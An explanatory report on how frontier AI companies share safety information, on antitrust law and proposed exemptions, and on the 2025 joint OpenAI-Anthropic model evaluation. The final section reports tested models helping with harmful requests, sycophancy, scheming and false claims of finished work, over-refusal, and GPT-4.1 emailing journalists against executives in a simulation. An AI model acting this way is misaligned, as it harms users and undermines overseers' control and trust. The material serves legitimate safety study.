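In August 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported independent tests that ran the same attacks on four frontier models. The testers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest. This gap is some indirect evidence that knowledge about safeguards does not spread freely between companies, but it could have other causes. A company with a weak model may have received warnings and not acted on them, and a warning about one jailbreak does not give the recipient a filter that stops hundreds. The interpretation also depends on whether the companies being compared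 are all members of the agreement.

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic outside measurement of sharing, but it stops at the end of 2024, just before the agreement. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. On the four indicators for information sharing, all 16 companies got the point for joining a forum, nine for sharing with other companies, seven for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and two for sharing with government.

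FMF members signed the agreement three months after the study's evidence cutoff, so the seven companies got their point largely for belonging to the FMF. FMF members also did better across all 30 indicators, averaging 74.4 percent against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies, but they may just publish more. Repeating the study now would reveal little about the agreement because companies share information under it confidentially.

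### The record of cybersecurity sharing centres

Other industries have shared threat information for longer. An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, collects warnings of cyberattacks from companies in one sector, such as banking or electricity, and passes them on to the rest. The US government began to encourage these centres in 1998. In 2003, the economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* that members would try to free-ride on each other's security spending unless they were rewarded for contributing.

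Experience with a related government service suggests that this worry was reasonable. Through Automated Indicator Sharing, the US Department of Homeland Security exchanges technical signs of attack, such as hostile internet addresses, with companies and public bodies. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that participation and the volume of shared material had both fallen steeply since 2020. Much of the fall in volume occurred because one large contributor stopped sharing. The system had many recipients but depended on very few senders, even though a 2015 law protects companies from liability for sharing. This is only a partial guide to ISACs, which industries run for themselves, because their members may trust each other more.

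The FMF has an advantage over such systems because it has only six members, who would soon notice if one of them never sent anything, although they still could not tell whether it had anything to send. But sharing can expose FMF members in a way that it mostly doesn't expose banks. A bank that reports a hostile internet address reveals something about the attacker, and can often do so anonymously, whereas a company that reports a jailbreak reveals something about its own product, and may be identifiable because the jailbreak works only on its models. The record of the cybersecurity centres is therefore probably a fair guide to how FMF members will share information about threats, but a poor guide to how they will share information about vulnerabilities and capabilities.

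In June 2026 the FMF's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that its channel complements the ISACs and that strengthening existing channels would work better than creating new ones (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He has an obvious interest in this view, but strengthening existing channels may still be faster, since the FMF took about a year to agree on terms among only six companies.

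### Distillation and commercial self-protection

In April 2026 the press reported that frontier developers were also exchanging information about distillation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each raised the problem publicly in February. This is the clearest case of a warning about danger that also protects the companies' income, because a rival that copies a model cheaply can undercut the company that paid to develop it.

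Meserole argues that distillation endangers the public in two ways. A copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, so hostile states can use distillation to speed up their own AI programmes. And if the copier releases the model openly, anyone can use it for attacks without a company monitoring its use. He concludes that efforts to secure American infrastructure will fail unless someone also deals with distillation.

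The mechanism is plausible, but the conclusion is too strong, because stopping all copying would not stop people from misusing AI companies' own products. In the same testimony, Meserole describes attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea who already use advanced AI agents at many stages of an attack, and low-skilled criminals who sell ransomware written with AI. Some of the reports he cites come from Google and Anthropic and concern misuse of their own products.

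Whether the companies' interests match the public's depends on what someone copies. If a network of fake accounts is collecting thousands of answers about finding software flaws, both the public and the companies gain when one company describes the accounts to the others. If a start-up is copying a model's skill at answering customers' complaints, the companies lose money, but the public is in little extra danger and might get a cheaper product. Meserole's definition of harmful distillation covers copying on an industrial scale outside the provider's terms of service. The companies write those terms, so they partly decide what counts as a threat.

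The FMF's rules seem to allow the first exchange, since "threats" include unauthorised access to a model, and to forbid using the information just to protect sales. Outsiders could not tell which was happening. Meserole asked Congress for clearer antitrust guidance, especially on distillation, which suggests that the companies are unsure how much they may share. Distillation is also an easy subject for rivals to cooperate on, because they face a common opponent and the warning does not embarrass the sender. Frequent exchanges about it would therefore be only weak evidence that the companies would also report their own failures.

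### Should a shared warning count as a report?

The FMF's May 2026 brief raises the concern that reporting duties could discourage sharing, and the earlier example of North and South shows how. When a theft at South would cost North $50 million, sending a warning left North $1 million better off on average. Suppose the warning also counts as a report to a regulator and carries a 20 percent chance of an investigation that would cost North $10 million. This adds $2 million to the average cost of the warning, so sending it would leave North $1 million worse off on average than keeping quiet.

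However, the calculation assumes that North can avoid the duty by keeping quiet. A law could instead require North to report any serious failure, whether or not it has told South. Sharing would then add little to North's legal risk beyond leaving a record of what North knew and when. The FMF therefore has a good case against treating a message to other members as a report, but not against reporting duties in general, which the brief accepts for serious incidents. Legislators could also stop regulators from using shared warnings as evidence, though a company might then share a damaging fact mainly to get that protection.

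A more serious objection to closed exchange is that it can take the place of telling the public. A company under pressure from legislators can truthfully say that it already shares safety information, without telling them anything about its models. The FMF replies that some material is too dangerous to publish and that it puts other findings on its website. This reply is convincing for a working jailbreak, but much less so for the fact that a model can now find unknown flaws in common software. Hospitals and power companies need to know this, and it gives attackers no instructions.

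Published research can also go unnoticed. Meserole told Congress that policymakers knew little about how AI's hacking abilities were developing, although researchers had documented the trend for nearly two years. In early 2025 one team publicly forecast that the best score on a well-known programming test would rise from about 60 to 87 percent by early 2026. The leading models scored about 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why legislators were surprised, though they might have paid attention sooner if the companies had shared their unpublished results.

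Closed exchange also excludes outsiders who find flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) argues that external researchers need effective channels for reporting jailbreaks. An external researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models can't take part in the FMF's exchange and has to rely on a member to pass it on.

### A standards body outside the FMF

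In September 2026 it emerged that three of the six members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were planning a more ambitious project, their own standards body. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed an American-led body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, that would test advanced models before release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that the plan for federal oversight stalled when a draft executive order won too little support within the administration. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without federal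 oversight.

They provisionally call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, Li Jia's Chinese summary of that report, the body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises and accredit auditors. Clearer promises would be useful, since Wang and colleagues found the White House commitments so vaguely worded that they had to invent their own criteria. The summary does not mention an exchange of warnings between companies, so the body would probably work alongside the FMF's agreement.

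The planners had not decided who would be members of the body, or whether it would test models itself or leave testing to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They expected to exclude Meta and many developers of open models from the first round of assessments, but to include them later if their models became capable enough.

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, but his concern is reasonable, because whoever defines a "frontier" model also decides which rivals must pay for tests. Business Today reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane thinks the three companies can cooperate on safety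 without the antitrust waiver that Anthropic proposed. Li also quotes a skeptic who had worked with the FMF and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding a new institution.

The companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had not announced that it had started work or said how it would enforce its standards. FINRA, the model for the plan, can fine American brokers and bar them from the industry because the law requires them to join such a body and a federal commission supervises it. Without similar backing, the new body could do little about a company that refused to join or decided to leave.

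## What antitrust law allows competitors to share

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on matters that each should decide alone, such as prices, but it does not forbid them to talk to each other. A warning about a jailbreak is very different from such an agreement, but a joint decision to slow AI development is close to one. Since September 2026, politicians and companies have argued over whether AI developers need an antitrust exemption, a statute that takes certain conduct outside these laws. People on both sides often speak of "safety cooperation" in general, although the law treats its forms very differently.

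### Agreements that courts condemn and agreements they weigh

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. The ban also applies only to agreements, so a company that decides by itself to delay a model does not break it. Felstead points out that courts have also rejected the view that rivals break it by watching and following each other.

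Courts condemn some kinds of agreement "per se", meaning without examining their effect on the market. These usually include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight considers this classification decisive for an agreement to slow AI development, because good motives are unlikely to save an agreement condemned per se.

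Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. One of the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks the decision arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition. If so, AI companies could not defend a slowdown by proving that it prevented accidents. They would have to show that it helped competition, perhaps by producing models that cautious customers were willing to buy.

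Exchanging information can also break the law, because it can help rivals coordinate without an explicit agreement. If North tells South that it will release its next model in May at $30 a month, South no longer has to worry about an earlier or cheaper release, and can release its own model later or charge more for it. Exchanges of private, current information about prices, output or release dates are therefore the most suspect.

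Sharing information through an intermediary does not remove the antitrust risk. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City, whose owners allegedly fixed room rates by feeding private data on prices and occupancy into the same software. A federal appeals court revived the suit in July 2026, although another had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. An exchange run by a body such as the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is much safer if members send technical warnings and leave out their business plans.

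The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue. A company may therefore still face a lawsuit after persuading one administration that its plans are harmless. Private plaintiffs who win can usually collect three times their losses.

### Four forms of cooperation

If North tells South about the jailbreak that splits an attack on a hospital into twelve harmless-looking tasks, the legal risk is low, because the warning can improve South's product and South decides for itself how to respond. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaborations under the rule of reason. The risk rises if North adds that it will postpone its next model until it has fixed the problem, because that tells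 a competitor its release plan. North's lawyers can remove that sentence without making the warning less useful.

A joint test is also fairly safe if North and South run agreed tests on models already open to the public. Testing unreleased models is riskier, because South's testers would learn what North is about to sell and how good it is. The companies could keep the testers apart from their product teams or have an outsider run the tests. They could also compare methods and dangerous results but not launch dates, and each would still decide alone whether to release its model.

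A shared release threshold limits that freedom. North and South might agree not to release any model that breaks into a test copy of a hospital network in more than 5 percent of attempts until the model passes further safety tests. Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed broadly similar checkpoints. If a standards body published the threshold and each company decided whether to follow it, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If the companies bound themselves to the threshold and punished violators, their agreement would look more like a restriction of output. The threshold could also keep out a small competitor that cannot afford the tests. Another of the Chamber's experts warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

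The riskiest case is an agreed delay, in which North and South promise each other not to release new models for six months. Felstead examines a scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers pause work on similar models until someone has studied the danger and put precautions in place. The legal risk depends on who makes the decision:

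| How the pause comes about | Felstead's view of the risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The companies sign a contract with each other | High, because a court might condemn it outright as an output restriction |
| Each company promises an independent auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason |
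| A law or regulator orders the pause | None under antitrust law |

The promises that companies would find most useful are therefore the ones most likely to raise antitrust problems. In some of the race models, a company wants to stop only if its rivals stop too. Merely hoping that they will is lawful but may not be enough, while a binding contract would reassure everyone but might be illegal. In its charter, OpenAI makes a related promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building very advanced AI and start assisting it. Felstead notes that stopping could be OpenAI's decision alone, but that the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance, which could turn the arrangement into an agreement.

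The difference between sharing information and coordinating pace may be less clear in practice than in these examples. If North tells South that its new model is dangerous and that it has paused training, and South then pauses too, a court would have to decide whether South had reacted to a warning or accepted an invitation to coordinate.

The subscribers' suit of 18 September raises this problem. They claim that the four companies reached an agreement largely on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reports that the subscribers do not object to any company slowing down on its own. They therefore have to show that the endorsements were part of an agreement, not just similar opinions. They may also have to show that they would have got better products without the agreement. Legal 500 describes a case in which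 a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would have been available without the deals.

### What existing protections cover

Several older measures already protect parts of this cooperation, though none of them was written for AI.

| Measure | What it offers | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
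| Cybersecurity policy statement (2014) | Assurance from the Justice Department and the FTC about sharing technical threats | Does not bind private plaintiffs or cover the pace of development |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | An exemption for exchanging signs of attack, defences and related help | Covers only cybersecurity |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act (1993) | The rule of reason and lower damages for joint research and standards work | Excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution |
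| Business-review procedure | The Justice Department's view of one proposed plan | Gives limited comfort against other plaintiffs |
| Collaboration guidelines (2000) | An explanation of how the agencies judged joint projects | The agencies withdrew them in December 2024 |

According to the 2014 statement, well-designed exchanges of technical information, such as signs of an attack, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq considers it a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for discussing release dates or the speed of development. Such statements only describe how the agencies intend to use their powers, although courts may find them persuasive.

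The 2015 Act gives stronger protection because it is a statute. Its exemption would probably cover the password trick, which is a method of attacking computer systems. It would probably not cover a discovery that a model can help design a dangerous biological virus, since that is not a threat to a computer system. Congress has so far extended the Act only to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The annual defence bill passed by the House of Representatives would extend it to the end of 2035 and add a definition of AI.

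The joint-research statute grew out of a 1984 law whose supporters argued that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Under the statute, North and South could sign a contract to develop tests together and notify the two agencies. A court would then have to apply the rule of reason. If the companies lost, they could limit damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses instead of three times that amount. If they won, they might recover their legal fees.

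This protection fits a planned testing project better than a quick warning between engineers, because the relevant clause covers people who make or carry out a contract. The protection would probably not cover an agreement to delay. Felstead suggests amending the statute to allow time-limited pauses that are tied to newly discovered dangers and open to review.

The loss of the 2000 guidelines probably matters less than it seems. In them, the agencies promised to leave some projects alone, for example if the partners together held no more than 20 percent of the market or if at least three independent research efforts could replace theirs. Felstead doubts that this promise would have helped frontier developers, which are few and large. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would treat less clear cases. Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review, but a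 new plan may need a new request, and a letter about joint tests would not settle whether the same companies could agree on a delay.

### The Schiff–Banks bill, clause by clause

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican), with House allies from both parties, introduced a bill to fill some of these gaps. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026), in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, presents the bill mainly as a defence against foreign companies that copy American models by distillation. The office says the bill follows the 2015 Act and would cover exchanges through bodies such as the FMF. Google is the only frontier developer the office lists as a supporter.

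The text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* goes well beyond distillation. It covers six risks:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an organisation they control, steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone build or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
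- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, with serious effects on security or public health.
- AI substantially weakens the ability of its developers, users or regulators to monitor, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps other AI improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or serves one of the four states.

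The hospital jailbreak would fit the item on cyber weapons. A finding that a model gives bad medical advice would probably not fit any of the six items, so companies that shared it would have to rely on existing law. The bill would also offer little help against an American start-up that copies a model's skill at answering customers' complaints, because copying that skill does not create any of the listed dangers.

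Under the bill, companies could exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk without telling the government. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one company could lend another its engineers as well as send a warning. Both would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the risk. The bill defines that phrase to allow other purposes only if they are an insubstantial part of what the companies do.

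**Delay with notice.** Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI to reduce a covered risk. Before starting, they would have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need the department's approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay and no waiting period, so companies could in principle start a delay the same day they send the notice.

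A company that receives information would keep the exemption only if it used the information for security and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. This addresses the worry that South's product team will learn from North's warning. But the penalty may be weak, because South would lose only its protection from antitrust suits, and using the warning to build a better model does not normally break antitrust law. North would still need a contract to stop South from using the warning this way.

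**Burden of proof.** The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the companies would have to prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. This could be difficult for an agreed delay, because releasing new models less often also saves companies money and lets them sell their old ones for longer. A court might have to read years of internal messages to find out which reason mattered. Even companies that won could spend a great deal on the case, so the exemption would reduce their fear of lawsuits without removing it.

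**Price-fixing and boycotts.** *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists price-fixing, market division, boycotts and monopolisation as conduct that stays illegal. The bill's clause about these practices applies only to exchanges of information, not to agreed delays. Companies that used a delay to divide a market would presumably fail the exclusive-purpose test, but the drafters could have avoided doubt by applying the clause to delays too.

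The Justice Department would have to keep the notices, and anything that reveals their substance, secret from the public. It could use them only to decide whether to seek a court order against the companies. Some secrecy makes sense because a notice might describe how to build a weapon, but the bill protects every notice, including one that says only which companies have agreed to wait and for how long. Academics and customers might never learn that a delay existed. The bill also seems to prevent the department from using a notice to warn a hospital regulator about the danger that caused the delay, although the companies could still warn the regulator themselves.

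The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their purpose, or if their actions were likely to increase the covered risks overall. A government that opposed a slowdown might argue that slowing down would help a Chinese developer catch up and use AI against the United States.

In early December 2026 it was still unclear whether Congress would adopt any exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier that year. But in July the Senate failed to open debate on its version, and leaders of both chambers later negotiated a compromise. At the start of December they expected to release the text within days, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027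 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026), and if the exemption is not law by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Competition law in Europe

An American exemption would not protect companies from European law, which applies to agreements that affect competition in the European Union, wherever the companies are based. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans anticompetitive agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports a senior European official's view that the Commission can pursue companies over pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement, because exchanging information can be enough. The same principle would make it risky for AI companies to tell each other their release plans, although the official was not discussing AI safety.

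European law also has exceptions. Companies can defend an agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are necessary and that enough competition remains. A joint safety test could probably meet these conditions. An agreed delay would be much harder to defend, because consumers would get new models later and the companies would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would have worked. A separate 2023 regulation protects some joint research.

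### Who wants an exemption, and why

Anthropic's requests have grown since 2024, when it asked American regulators for guidance on how companies could cooperate on safety under existing law. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on limits to development, possibly including how much computing power they use and how far they let AI improve other AI. He accepted that some of this would need government support. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the government at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

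OpenAI sees less need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company could begin giving people confidence in AI safety without either, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He and Amodei may not disagree much about the law. As Altman suggests, companies can probably discuss tests and standards today, but a binding limit on training would be much riskier. It is also unclear how narrow the industry's request is. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

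The phrase in that headline comes from Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, who said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". A moat is an advantage that keeps competitors out. Safety rules can cost a small company a larger share of its income than they cost Google, and an exemption might also let the largest companies decide together how fast the industry develops AI. This is a good reason to distrust companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. But the argument is mainly about their motives, and the public may need a rule even if a company profits from it.

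Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, argues that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. On this view, a company that fears its own model should not sell it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, says that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Both arguments work well for a company that can fix its model alone, but less well when each company would wait if its rivals did, because a company that waits alone may lose customers to a less careful one. Existing law could solve that problem only if it made the less careful company wait too.

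Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division in September, also considered existing law flexible enough, but he invited the companies to bring him specific concerns. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted likewise opposed an exemption, and many of them thought guidance or a prompt business-review letter would help. One preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentives to prevent the risks themselves.

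Guidance would probably be enough for sharing reports of flaws and running joint tests, where the law is already fairly favourable and companies mainly lack certainty. A binding delay would require a statute or a government order, because private plaintiffs could still sue despite guidance and a later administration could withdraw it. An order would leave the decision with officials who answer to the public, whereas the Schiff–Banks bill would leave it largely with the companies. But companies could act within days of discovering a danger, while a regulator might take months.

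### Has the law actually deterred sharing?

Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter sharing, because a lawsuit costs a company money even if it wins. In the earlier example, warning South left North $1 million better off on average. A 1 percent chance of a lawsuit that costs $150 million would turn this into an average loss of $500,000. North's lawyers could therefore advise against the warning even if they believed it was almost certainly legal.

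The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Felstead cites Anthropic's request for clarity and a remark in the 2000 guidelines that the perception of hostile antitrust laws may deter useful collaboration. These show that companies and regulators worried about deterrence, but they don't show that anyone withheld a particular warning. Schiff's office asserts that legal uncertainty discourages developers from working together on threats, but its summary gives no example. Some of the bill's supporters suspect that companies use the law partly as a pretext for not sharing. Sunny Gandhi of the campaign group Encode AI said that with an exemption, companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

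Companies have also cooperated without one. The FMF's members reached their agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Antitrust law may still have prolonged the FMF's year of negotiations, and it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already public. But the companies also had to protect trade secrets, and nobody has published enough about the negotiations to show how much of the delay or caution came from the law.

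Legal protection also does not guarantee that companies will share, as the decline of the US government's exchange for cyber threat information showed. Commercial pressure may be the larger obstacle. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. An antitrust exemption would help only if the companies agreed to slow down together.

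There is better reason to think that the law deters agreements about pace. Such agreements carry serious legal risk, and the subscribers sued only six days after Amodei published his essay. Khan or Kanter would see this deterrence as a sign that the law is working, since it exists to stop competitors from jointly restricting what they sell. To show that it also stops useful warnings, companies would need to say how many their lawyers blocked and why. If Congress passes an exemption, the FMF could compare the number and seriousness of its members' warnings in the year before and the year after.

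## Companies testing each other's models

In a joint evaluation, companies run their own safety tests on each other's models, so each may find flaws that the other's staff never looked for. A warning from a competitor covers only what that competitor has found and decided to send. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, in what OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. Both companies have since released much newer models, so the scores are of little use for judging today's products, but they are still good evidence of what rivals can learn this way.

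### How the 2025 exercise worked

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported its own models' results for comparison.

All six models were already public. The testers used them through the API, which other companies use to build software on a model. They did not use ChatGPT or the Claude app, which can add their own instructions and filters. Both companies also relaxed some of the safety filters outside the model because these would have interfered with the tests. Ordinary users therefore had more protection than the results suggest.

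| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main subjects | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| Main method | An AI "auditor" plays the user in long simulated conversations | Prepared sets of prompts, plus 13 simulated tasks |
| Scoring | A Claude model, with staff reading transcripts | Largely automated graders, with staff checking samples |

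*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise. The auditor, a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse, started from 250 scenarios. The main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The Claude model that scored the conversations did not see which model was being tested, unless that model gave its name.

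OpenAI (2025) published the other report. For its scheming tests, it ran each of the 13 tasks 100 times and counted how often a model deceived the people it worked for. In one task, OpenAI asked the model for software that is impossible to write, to see whether the model would claim to have finished it.

The companies showed each other their results in advance to avoid serious misunderstandings, and both published on 27 August. Anthropic's report described faults in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's described faults in Claude. Neither company has published the terms of the exercise, so outsiders can't tell whether either could have stopped the other from publishing a finding.

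### What the tests found

Bowman and colleagues considered none of the models "egregiously misaligned". Their most worrying results concerned misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, including some about drugs and terrorism, if the standing instructions encouraged cooperation. A direct request was usually enough. In a milder case, GPT-4.1 planned to move a 68-year-old widow who was afraid of volatile markets into risky investments, which would have roughly tripled her wealth manager's fees. Opus 4 did some of the same things, but it often cooperated less fully and only after users gave more elaborate excuses. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. In a separate experiment with a different auditor, however, o3 did no better than the Claude models.

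All six models showed sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage simulated users who seemed to have delusions. Typically a model first advised the user to get help, then began encouraging the user's beliefs after a few more messages. Anthropic exempts o3 from this criticism in its summary. But in one conversation, a simulated cancer patient claimed that an oncologist was poisoning them, and o3 gave detailed advice on collecting evidence without questioning the increasingly implausible story.

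OpenAI tested what happens when a user tries to talk a model out of the instructions that a business has given it. The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than the rest. In an easier test of keeping a password secret, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. Some of the failures were sensible. In one conversation, the model was instructed to speak only in poems, and the user said a friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave plain medical advice, which counts as a failure under the test's rules, though OpenAI considers it the right response.

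Scheming rates were almost the same across the companies. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates, and Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on than off. Some models' reasoning also included remarks that they might be in a test, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Why refusing and guessing don't give a ranking

The most widely reported result came from asking the models factual questions without letting them search the web. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 percent of them. On questions about real people, o3 refused about a tenth as often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers. It also made more false statements, known as hallucinations.

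Whether it is better for a model to refuse often or rarely depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right, and suppose a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good. An answer is then worth p − k(1 − p) on average, and a refusal is worth zero. In an invented example, two models each get 100 questions and are right half the time when they answer. The first refuses 70 questions, so it gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The second refuses 10, so it gets 45 right and 45 wrong.

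| Harm of a wrong answer (k) | Cautious model's score | Bold model's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −15 | −45 |

The bold model is better for someone trying to remember the name of a film, who will notice a wrong answer and try again, while the cautious one is better for a nurse checking a dose. In general, if two models are equally accurate when they answer, the one that answers more often is better when k is below p/(1 − p) and worse when k is above it.

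The example resembles one of OpenAI's results. On its set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. This also gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's generous interpretation that the refusals show the Claude models are aware of their uncertainty. If Claude could have answered as many questions correctly as o3 and refused mainly those it would have got wrong, its remaining answers should have been more accurate than o3's. So either Claude could answer fewer questions correctly, or it refused many that it would have got right. On music and entertainment, Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent of the questions and got only a quarter of the rest right.

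A developer can also improve on both counts by building a model that has learned more facts or better estimates whether its answers are correct. GPT-4o, which did not use reasoning, had the best overall result on the questions about people. When OpenAI let the models search the web, they all did extremely well, so the test is weak evidence of how often users got false answers.

Refusing for lack of knowledge is also different from refusing for fear of doing harm. In Anthropic's simulated conversations, o3 turned down harmless requests more often than any other model, in about 4 percent of cases, compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. On factual questions, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought OpenAI's models should refuse more often and Anthropic's should attempt more answers, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*.

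### What each company learned

Neither report names a flaw that a company discovered only because its competitor had tested the model. OpenAI writes that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own research priorities, and that it had already seen the strength of its reasoning models internally. Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its models and gained new evidence on robustness and instruction-following, but doesn't say which results surprised it. The high refusal rate may well have been one of them, since OpenAI recommended giving it specific attention in future.

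Whistleblowing is the best example of something a company might have missed. OpenAI called it one of the "specialized domains" outside its usual priorities. Anthropic had already reported that Claude sometimes contacted outsiders when it seemed to discover serious wrongdoing, and its testers found that OpenAI's models occasionally did the same. Without these tests, people might have thought the behavior was peculiar to Claude. In one simulation, GPT-4.1 ran a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting over 200 times as much water per person as the slums. When executives moved to undo its changes, it emailed journalists.

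Both companies reported improvements, but the exercise probably didn't cause most of them. OpenAI says that GPT-5 was less sycophantic, made fewer false statements and was harder to misuse. It launched GPT-5 in early August, about a month after the tests ended, and says a major effort to reduce sycophancy was already under way. Anthropic found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.1, and it changed Claude's standing instructions to reduce sycophancy further. Each company measured its own progress. The check would have been stronger if each had rerun the original tests on the other's new model.

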